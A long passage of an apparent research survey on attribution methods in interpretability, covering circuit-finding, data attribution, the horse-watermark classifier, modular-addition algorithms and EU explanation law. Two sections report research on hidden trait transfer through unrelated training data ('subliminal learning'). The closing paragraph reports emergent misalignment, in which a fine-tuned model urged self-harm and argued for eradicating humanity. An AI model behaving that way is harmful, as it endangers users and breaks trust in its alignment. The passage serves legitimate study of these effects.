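Zhang and colleagues also predict that seeing the fields together will lead to new methods. The clearest example, edge attribution patching (EAP), is older than their paper. Researchers looking for a circuit often score the connections between components as well as the components themselves. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so patching them one at a time is slow. EAP applies attribution patching to the connections and estimates all their effects together.

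Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) noticed in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the formula for EAP was "essentially identical" to gradient × input with a baseline, so it had the same weakness of scoring a connection 0 wherever the output is flat. They addressed this with a technique from input attribution, averaging the gradients at five points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and called the result EAP-IG.

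They compared circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, measuring how much of the model's performance remained when they corrupted every connection outside the circuit. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six:

- For naming the country of a given capital, the improvement was at least 0.2 at every circuit size, where 1 means matching the full model.
- For choosing a year later than a given one, it was about 0.1 for small circuits.
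- For matching a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits did not work at all below 1,000 connections. The other methods gave a high score to an essential connection between the input and the first MLP block.
- For the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits based on real activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching scores, and EAP's correlation was lower. But EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the size of each effect more accurately than EAP. Hanna and colleagues attribute its success to better scores for the few connections that matter most.

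Other researchers soon adopted the method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used it to follow circuits through many checkpoints because patching was too slow for that many. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to locate the circuits involved in editing a model's knowledge.

The history of EAP-IG also shows a drawback of keeping the fields apart. Arora and colleagues point out that a 2019 follow-up to Integrated Gradients had already extended it to internal components, under the name "conductance". Hanna and colleagues seem to have arrived at a nearly identical method independently. Conductance tracks how far an activation moves at each step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total movement. Conductance has a better theoretical justification, but recent benchmarks don't include it.

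### Relevance propagation in patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explainable AI method from 2015, starts with the output and works backwards through the layers, dividing each component's score among the components that fed into it. The rules for dividing the score are designed to keep the total the same at every layer.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules in attribution patching. Its method, relevance patching, still multiplies the difference between two activations by a rate, but the rate is a coefficient from relevance propagation instead of the ordinary gradient. In a transformer, this mostly means treating attention weights and rescaling factors as constants.

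Another RelP rule deals with multiplication. Many MLP blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, x × x equals 9 at x = 3. The gradient there is 6, so multiplying it by the change in x from 0 to 3 gives 18, twice the true output. The rule halves the gradient to correct this.

The researchers tested RelP on eight language models, using 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. On a model with 70 million parameters, the circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with Integrated Gradients using ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation. Nanda, who had introduced attribution patching, co-wrote the paper. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at the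 same time and used it to find their circuits of neurons.

Relevance propagation is not one of the eight methods in Han and colleagues' proof. Its success in patching is therefore better evidence that techniques transfer between fields than that local function approximation explains why they do.

### Results on a common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits. It uses each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures how far each circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to mask did best on this benchmark. The table gives Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1, where 0 is a perfect match.

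| Task | Random scores | EAP | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

On this larger model, neither borrowed method beats plain EAP on average. The benchmark evaluates connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, while RelP's advantage in Arora and colleagues' other experiments was with single neurons. The gains from borrowing a technique therefore depend on the model, the task and the size of the components.

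The more general idea of averaging has also transferred between the approaches. SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs, TRAK averages over trained models, and causal tracing can average over several corrupted runs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

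### The empty cells

Zhang and colleagues' full table has three empty cells, which they present as opportunities for research. For components, it has no second-order method and no game-theoretic method other than Shapley values. For training data, it has no method that learns a mask. Researchers have successfully adapted a method from one area to another before. Ghorbani and Zou published Data Shapley, a method for valuing training data, in 2019 and applied the same idea to neurons a year later.

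There is less evidence that the empty cells have led to anything. EAP-IG and RelP both improved a type of method that component attribution already had. Barez and colleagues' 2026 account of circuit discovery describes newer gradient and mask-learning methods, but none based on the Hessian or on other game-theoretic values. Their survey also mentions new work that connects training data to internal features, but this joins two columns of the grid instead of filling an empty cell in one.

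One gap may also be partly due to how methods are classified. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses reinforcement learning to give each training example a probability of selection, adjusting the probabilities according to the resulting model's performance. This closely resembles learning a mask over the training data, but they list it outside their three categories.

### Different interventions and different costs

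Critics of the unified view can object that the same formula may describe very different experiments. Deleting a word changes only the input, and ablating a neuron changes only the model. Removing a training example and retraining produces another model, whose parameters may all differ from the original's. A score of 0.3 would therefore measure a different effect in each experiment.

The amount of computation required differs just as much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data attribution needs more, because each perturbation requires retraining. They argue that the fields share a bottleneck because they share techniques, so an improvement in one may help the others. For example, one sampling method from data attribution reuses each run to estimate the scores of all the factors. This is a reasonable answer on efficiency, but halving the number of runs matters much more when each run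 trains a model than when it processes one sentence.

The difference also affects which methods can be tested, so similar mathematics doesn't guarantee similar confidence in the results. A researcher can check an estimated score for an attention head by patching the head, but checking the score of a training document requires retraining, which nobody can do routinely for a large language model.

### What the shared form leaves out

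Sparse autoencoders do not fit in the grid. Zhang and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder learns new components instead of scoring the ones the model already has. Researchers can then apply attribution to the new components, for example by using attribution patching to find which of them affect the verb a model produces. But the autoencoder's purpose is to discover those components, and it does so without attribution.

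The grid also does not explain an algorithm. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG have increasingly automated the search for circuits, but that explaining what a circuit's parts do still largely requires human analysis, as it did for the indirect-object circuit.

Most of data-centric AI, such as cleaning and collecting data, is missing too. Barez and colleagues exclude such work from their survey because filtering or rebalancing a training corpus is an intervention, not a way of understanding an existing model.

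Zhang and colleagues reply that their categories cover most representative attribution methods, and they call attribution only a "key branch" of mechanistic interpretability. This answers the objection but limits the thesis, because the evidence supports a shared mathematics for much of attribution, not for the three fields as a whole.

### Separate standards

Another objection is that the fields have done well separately and should continue that way, since each has its own natural comparisons. Researchers can compare input attribution with models that are readable from the start, data attribution with other ways of choosing a small training set, and component attribution with methods for pruning networks. Zhang and colleagues accept that these comparisons are easier within a field, but argue that researchers can still use a unified view as well.

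Experience suggests that a test developed for one approach can sometimes, but not always, be used in another. Keyword search exposed serious weaknesses in data attribution, and it has no obvious equivalent for attention heads. But the test with randomised networks began with saliency maps, and Méloux and colleagues now recommend it for probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses.

Zhang and colleagues read Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the word "mechanistic" as support for unification. The history describes communities that use the same terms in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues reason that if the definitions differ because of history and culture, the methods behind them need not be independent. That is plausible for the formulas, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's strict definition of "mechanistic" also requires a causal account of the model's internal representations.

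### Is data attribution mechanistic?

Barez and colleagues similarly require a mechanistic method to examine the model's internals and intervene on them. By this standard, data attribution is generally not mechanistic, because most of its methods use gradients or text search instead of intermediate representations.

The case is stronger on the first requirement than on the second. Leave-one-out retraining is an intervention, and it can show that an example caused a change in behaviour, but it can't show how the trained model carries out that behaviour. Influence functions use the model's parameters, and Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each layer separately, but the output is a list of influential documents, which doesn't describe a circuit.

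Barez and colleagues include data attribution in their survey anyway, partly because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis. They also note that influence functions were introduced to language models to complement mechanistic analysis, with the aim of connecting the influence of data to the components responsible. They cover input attribution only briefly because it identifies which inputs matter without explaining the computation, but they accept that it can suggest what to test.

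This position is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' claim that the methods differ mainly in perspective. Multiplying a change by a gradient can produce a score for a word, a document or an attention head. Barez and colleagues' criteria depend on which of these is scored and on whether an intervention confirms the result.

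## Which questions does each approach answer best?

Most explanations answer the question "Why this and not that?" Suppose someone asks why a language model continues "In 2008 American voters elected Barack" with "Obama". The answer depends on the alternative they have in mind. If they are comparing the sentence with one that has "Bill" instead of "Barack", which would make "Clinton" more likely, the word "Barack" explains the difference. If they are comparing the model with one that never saw news about the election, the explanation is in the training data. If they want to know whether the model retrieves the name directly or first works out that the sentence is about a president, they have to look inside the network.

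| Question | Approach | Intervention | Access needed | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output and not the one for a changed input? | Input attribution, counterfactual explanations | Change the input | The ability to run the model; for gradients, its parameters too | How the model uses that part of the input, and why it learned to |
| Why this model and not one trained on other data? | Data attribution | Remove or reweight training examples | The training data, plus the means to retrain or the model's gradients | How the trained model carries out the behaviour |
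| Why by this internal route and not another? | Component attribution, circuit analysis | Ablate or patch activations | Parameters and activations | Why training produced this route |

One approach can miss what another would reveal. Zhang and colleagues point out that input attribution may show no reliance on sensitive parts of the input even when component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

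The question about training data also has two versions, because examples that a model sees late in training influence it more than those it saw early. One is what would happen if developers left out an example, reshuffled the rest and trained again, which datamodels and TRAK estimate. The other is how much the example influenced the existing model, given the point in training at which it appeared. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that researchers often confuse the two.

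### The classifier that recognised horses by a tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers that found horses in it almost equally well. A deep neural network had an average precision of 81.60%, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. The other classifier scored 80.45% using an older method called Fisher vectors, which summarises small patches of a picture as statistics and weighs them with a linear formula.

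The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heatmap for each classifier. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag.

They then tested this by changing the pictures. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier predicted a horse. These tests answer the question about the input more firmly than the heatmap does, since some heatmaps look convincing even for untrained networks.

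A heatmap covers only one picture, so the researchers also grouped the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity. They found that the classifier used four strategies, each relying on a different cue: a horse and rider, hurdles and other signs of a riding event, a tag in upright pictures, or a tag in wide ones. The same analysis exposed a fault in the neural network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the researchers' software had added to make the pictures square.

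The training data show that the tag was useful because about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the dataset's creators had collected pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark. But a count of tags shows only that the classifier could have learned from them. To find out what the tags contributed, someone would have to erase them from the training pictures, train the classifier again and test whether it now relies on the horses. The experiments with the cropped horse picture and the sports car do not answer this, because they changed the pictures given to a classifier that was already trained.

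The data are only part of the explanation. The neural network also learned from PASCAL pictures, taken from a later edition, but it had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes zebras and several kinds of cat. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this earlier training made it less sensitive to accidental cues. They also blame the design of the Fisher vector classifier, which computes separate statistics for different areas of a picture and can therefore give a large weight to one corner.

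Neural networks can still learn the same shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a VGG16 network on the PASCAL pictures and found that the watermark was highly relevant to its prediction of a horse. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the same reliance on the watermark in a network that learned to detect horses as anomalies.

### Tying the cue to internal units

A heatmap that highlights a tag doesn't reveal whether the model detects letters, thin white lines or just a bright patch. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed a method that can tell these apart. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, in which neuron j passes this part of its relevance Rⱼ back to neuron i:

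R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributes to the input of neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Concept relevance propagation applies the rule to one chosen channel at a time and sets the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero. If the prediction "dog" has a relevance of 10, of which 6 passes through a channel for fur and 4 through a channel for eyes, the method produces a heatmap for fur that adds up to 6 and one for eyes that adds up to 4.

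To find out what a channel stands for, the researchers look at the pictures in which it was most relevant to the prediction, rather than most active, because an active channel can count for one answer and against another. In one network, several channels for buttons were active on pictures of both remote controls and laptops, but those for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop".

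Achtibat and colleagues found a cue similar to the horse tag in a version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet. For a picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a band containing a watermark, and the most relevant channels in that band detected the white strokes of written characters. They switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and measured the network's confidence. They found that the channels helped the network recognise the safe, but that it could do so without them.

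One of these channels also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. But the network used the same channel to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it to remove the shortcut could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas, and a heatmap for the safe would not show that risk.

The researchers also changed activations directly, in a network that classified skin lesions. Many of its training pictures contained coloured plasters, which have no medical significance. The researchers used a form of activation patching, copying the activations for a plaster in one picture into the network's activations for 160 pictures without plasters. The average scores shifted from one diagnosis towards another, and in some cases the prediction changed. This is direct evidence that the network uses its internal representation of a plaster,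 but it doesn't show which training pictures led it to do so.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The two horse classifiers gave different answers once someone removed the tag. Other models give the same answers throughout but compute them differently.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Many of the networks reached perfect accuracy on test examples and represented the numbers as points on a circle, but they used two different algorithms.

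In the Clock algorithm, the network adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 2 is at 60° and 3 is at 90°. The sum of the angles is 150°, the position of 5. To add angles u and v, the network can use the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

which requires multiplying one input by the other. Attention heads can do this.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 2 and 3, this midpoint is at 75°, and doubling the angle gives 150° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. It can do this without multiplication, using absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU.

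The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

The formulas for the logit of a possible answer c show both the similarity and the difference:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

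The number w sets the spacing on the circle. Both logits are normally highest when c is the correct sum, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula lowers the correct logit when a and b are far apart on the circle.

The networks' final answers therefore can't distinguish the algorithms, but their logits can, and so can gradients with respect to the input, the basic tool of input attribution. The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the vectors for a and b, so a small change to either has the same effect. The gradients for the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in a network that used the Pizza algorithm and 33% in one that used the Clock algorithm.

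Input attribution can help identify a mechanism once someone has worked out what each candidate predicts. Zhong and colleagues also examined the network's internal vectors to discover and confirm the Pizza algorithm. When they restricted one network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Data attribution can't explain why a network learned one algorithm rather than the other, because networks of both kinds learned from the same sums. The difference came from the network's architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how freely its attention heads could adjust where they attend, from not at all to fully. Networks with little freedom mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with more freedom mostly learned the Clock algorithm, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, this change came at a higher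 level of freedom. None of the interventions in the table at the start changes the architecture, so a question about why training produced one algorithm and not another can fall outside all three approaches.

The level of detail a question requires also matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number by combining several pieces of partial information. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the groups single out one. At this level of description, the networks use the same algorithm, although they combine the two inputs differently.

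### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the answers. When asked about animals, the student may also favour cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

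The data are clearly a cause of the preference, because student models trained on numbers from an unbiased model don't acquire it. But nobody could find this cause by reading the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, both models start from parameters θ, and learning the trait moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ∇f(x) · Δ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Training the student to copy the teacher's output moves it by

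student's step = η × (∇f(x) · Δ) × ∇f(x)

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with Δ:

student's step · Δ = η × (∇f(x) · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the direction the teacher moved. If the student starts from different parameters, its gradient is a different vector, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

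This explains why shared starting parameters help, but researchers disagree about whether they are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, because only similar networks would link the same preference to the same patterns in the numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer without shared starting parameters. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every student trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small language models.

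| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase in the preferred animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore did not require shared starting parameters in these experiments, but it was usually much weaker without them. But when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token instead of from finished lists of numbers, models with the same origin had no consistent advantage.

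The signal in the data also takes different forms. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect. Tang and colleagues, however, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies of its first numbers. Students in the Pythia model family still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, and those in the OLMo family acquired 5–36%. In Pythia, much of the cause is therefore a property of the whole dataset, which a method that scores one example at a time could easily miss.

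Examining a student model's weights can reveal a trait that isn't apparent in its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait by comparing the changes that training made to the student's weights with directions for particular words in the original model. This works without access to the numbers the student was trained on, but it doesn't identify where the trait came from. That requires a comparison with a student trained on other data.

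### Does understanding a model require its history?

Because of subliminal learning, a model's origins are part of the explanation of its behaviour. Some researchers argue that these origins matter more than anything we could learn by examining the trained model.

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording made this case in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*. Their argument has three main premises:

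1. People understand a system when they have a description of it that is short enough to grasp.
2. A short description of how to produce a network exists. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define the architecture, the objective and the learning rule of a network that learns to recognise objects.
3. The trained network has millions of weights, which contain detailed knowledge of many kinds of object, so it has no comparably short description.

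In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?", Lillicrap and Kording conclude that we understand a network more through its architecture, objective and learning rule than through its trained weights. They suspect the same is true of brains and recommend that neuroscientists pay more attention to learning and development.

The third premise fails for networks that do modular addition, because a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what they learned. It is more plausible for large language models, where even the circuit for a single grammatical task has dozens of parts. A weakness of the first premise is that a description sufficient to build a network may not be enough to predict what it will do. Reading all the code behind the Fisher vector classifier, for example, would not have revealed that it relied on copyright tags. Still, the results on modular addition partly support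 Lillicrap and Kording, because the design of the attention heads was a good predictor of which of two algorithms a network would learn. Researchers had to study trained networks, however, to discover the two algorithms.

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues took a broader view the same year in *Machine Behaviour*. They start from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, what function it serves and how it evolved. Answering one question does not remove the need to answer the others. Rahwan and colleagues argue that researchers should ask all four about machines too, because machines also have mechanisms, acquire behaviour from data and experience, serve the purposes of the people who use them and inherit parts from earlier designs.

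The Fisher vector classifier's mechanism is the large weight it gives to a tag in the corner of the picture. This behaviour developed because a fifth of the horse pictures had tags. Its function was to raise the score on a benchmark that counted correct labels, regardless of how the classifier reached them. In evolutionary terms, it persisted because successive research groups reused the same pictures without noticing the tags. Input and component attribution address mechanism, and data attribution addresses development. None of the three approaches examines function or evolution, which depend on people and institutions. The comparison with biology is also loosest for evolution, because engineers can copy or redesign a system at will.

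Biderman and colleagues distinguish "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" and argue for asking the second question. An answer to the first applies to one set of weights, but an account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces, and could let researchers predict how a model will turn out before training it. Since they regard prediction and wide scope as marks of a good scientific theory, they conclude that a science of AI has to study training. They criticise most mechanistic interpretability research for describing what a finished model computes but not why those computations developed.

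Their best example is neurons that respond to only one class of picture. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand image classifiers, but later experiments found that they harmed performance. A study of training then explained them as leftovers from an early stage. Researchers who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for something important to how it works.

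Defenders of studying finished models reply that a model's output depends only on its parameters and its input, apart from any randomness in choosing the next token. A copy with the same parameters will behave identically even though it never went through training, so a complete account of how a model computes its output doesn't need to mention its history. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small without tracing any of it to training examples.

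The reply is correct about how a model works, but nobody has a complete account of a large model, and a model's training history can suggest where to look. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference at either the beginning or the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it. The difference must be somewhere in the teachers' parameters, as the reply implies, but the researchers found it by varying the training documents. Testing the teachers' own preferences would have missed it.

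The reply also doesn't address what will happen when a developer trains the next model. Biderman and colleagues measure progress on that question by three abilities: predicting a model's properties from its training, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces what developers want. So far, researchers can routinely predict the loss, but not most of the properties that matter to users. Biderman and colleagues accept that urgent safety problems often need quick fixes to finished models, and propose studying training in addition to making such fixes.

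### Users, developers and regulators

People affected by a decision usually want to know what would have changed it. Counterfactual explanations suit them best, provided they can make the suggested change. Someone refused a loan, for example, has no use for a list of attention heads and can do little with the knowledge that the model learned from old loan records.

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice supports a similar conclusion. A phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation under the EU's data protection law, but suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

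Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, such as one about credit or employment. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not prescribe a technical method, so the organisation does not have to provide attribution scores or a circuit. The right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

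An explanation can also address the right question and still mislead the person who reads it. Achtibat and colleagues showed people explanations of two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. People who saw heatmaps from Integrated Gradients were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would give, yet they reported the highest confidence of any group. People who saw explanations from concept relevance propagation were right 81% of the time, although they rated those explanations the least clear. The participants knew they were looking for a border, so finding an unknown fault would be harder.

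Developers can act on all three kinds of answer. If a classifier relies on a tag, they can crop the tag from each new picture, erase it from the training data and retrain, or change the internal units that detect it. Cropping takes little work but handles only the cues they know about. Retraining addresses the source of the problem but takes more work. Changing internal units can damage other abilities, as when one channel detects both watermarks and whiskers. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons to ask why a finished model gave a particular output, including product quality and legal compliance.

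Regulators need information about whole systems as well as single decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use input attribution to find discriminatory patterns, data attribution to trace harmful examples or copyright infringement, and component attribution to locate the parts of a model that need changing. EU rules currently require much less. Since August 2025, developers who release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers whose models were already on the market then have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most content.

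Such a summary can help a publisher find out whether a developer used its website, but not whether a particular article influenced an answer. It can also omit the details that matter most for a model's behaviour. A summary for a model trained on the PASCAL pictures might list Flickr as the source without mentioning that a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner.

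## Can the training data behind an internal mechanism be found?

Mechanistic analysis can show that a model uses an induction head to continue a repeated name, and data attribution can rank the documents that made an answer more likely. Neither identifies the documents from which the model learned the induction head. In 2026 several groups tried to find such documents by changing one step of the influence function.

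The influence function first estimates how the parameters would move if a training example z had more weight. It then multiplies this movement, −H⁻¹∇L(z), by the gradient of the loss on a test case. The second step works equally well for any other quantity f that changes smoothly with the parameters, including a measure of something inside the network:

score(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

If f measures how strongly an attention head copies repeated words, a positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the head.

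### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use this formula in three stages:

1. They locate the part of the network they want to explain. To find induction heads, they measure each head's attention on repeated random sequences.
2. They score training examples by their influence on that part. The gradients and the Hessian cover only the part's own parameters, and EK-FAC approximates the Hessian.
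3. They look for patterns in the top-scoring examples, then change the training data to test whether those examples matter.

For an induction head, f is the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the token it should copy. For a previous token head, f is its average attention to the preceding token. Chen and colleagues calculate both on random sequences so that f reflects what the head does rather than the particular words it processes.

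They tested the method on the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole training corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scored only the text from the period in which the head forms. For the smallest model's induction head, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999 and contained about a million text samples. They then repeated the training with the same settings and random seed, but either ignored the most influential samples (at most about 10% of those in the period) or inserted extra copies of them.

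Ignoring the samples delayed the induction heads or kept them weaker during the period, and repeating the samples made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. In the smallest model, the researchers also ablated the induction head and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell. Ranking the training runs by the size of this drop gave the same order as ranking them by the attention measure.

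The induction heads eventually reached about the same strength in all the runs. They even continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The most influential samples therefore affect when an induction head forms, not whether it does. Chen and colleagues call these samples "necessary for circuit development", but they are necessary only for the heads to form at the normal time.

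The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly over the period, so a sudden supply of special text did not trigger the induction heads either. When the researchers replaced the influential samples from one stretch of training with those from an earlier or later stretch, the substitutes also worked better than random ones. Induction heads seem to form once a model has seen enough text in which copying helps, rather than because of a few particular documents.

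### Repetitive text and in-context learning

Much of the most influential text would look like junk to someone cleaning a dataset. For the smallest model, it included LaTeX (code used to write mathematical papers), database rows, and files in the markup language XML that listed screen colours as long, nearly identical strings. One sample just repeated "Aczg". During training, a model can predict such text better by copying what came earlier in it.

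To test whether any text with repeated pairs of tokens would have this effect, Chen and colleagues inserted other text that contained the same two- and three-token sequences and was similar in subject and variety. This text strengthened the heads less than did the samples their method had chosen. The chosen samples had a weaker effect when f measured only where the head attends, and not what it copies.

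Samples chosen for one induction head influenced other induction heads about ten times as much as they influenced most other heads. The method therefore seems to find data for a kind of computation, even though it starts from a single head.

The researchers used this to make new training data. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate text that followed them. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the period by 10–16% in all four models. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than patterns from its own top samples, which raised the score by only 2.6%. Choosing data to produce a desired internal structure is also called patterning.

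Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text. Their score was the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, so lower is better. In-context learning improved when extra data strengthened the induction heads and worsened when missing data hindered them.

This causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning is less direct than the researchers suggest, because they changed the data and not only the heads. Repetitive text could also teach other parts of the network to use earlier text, and they accept that such confounders may remain. Ablating the heads in a trained model is a cleaner test, and they cite earlier work in which doing so made models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt.

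### Larger models and indirect effects

Chen and colleagues also scored training data for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scoring took 80 GPU hours for the smaller model and 384 for the larger. The evidence is only qualitative because retraining the models would have taken far longer. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, numbered episode titles and tables of monthly figures. A model could plausibly learn an induction head from such samples, but a person could have picked out repetitive documents without any scores.

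Larger models also seem to respond in a more complicated way. Changing the data moved most heads' scores in the same direction in the model with 14 million parameters, but in the one with 160 million, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, as if one had taken over from another. Data that weakens one head might then have little effect on what the whole model can do.

Restricting the calculation to one part's parameters also leaves out indirect effects. For example, a document that strengthens a previous token head also improves the induction head that relies on it, but the induction head's score omits this effect. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but decided that they could then no longer tell the two heads' contributions apart.

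The most serious restriction is that researchers need to know what a part does before they can write down f. They could do this for induction heads, which they had studied for years, but nobody knows the circuit for most behaviour of large models, such as giving dangerous advice. A preliminary test on sparse autoencoders avoids the need for a circuit, but it is weak evidence so far. The top samples for a feature that responds to LaTeX contained LaTeX, so a keyword search would also have found them.

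### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can appear after training on data that seems to have little to do with it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity (described in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment.

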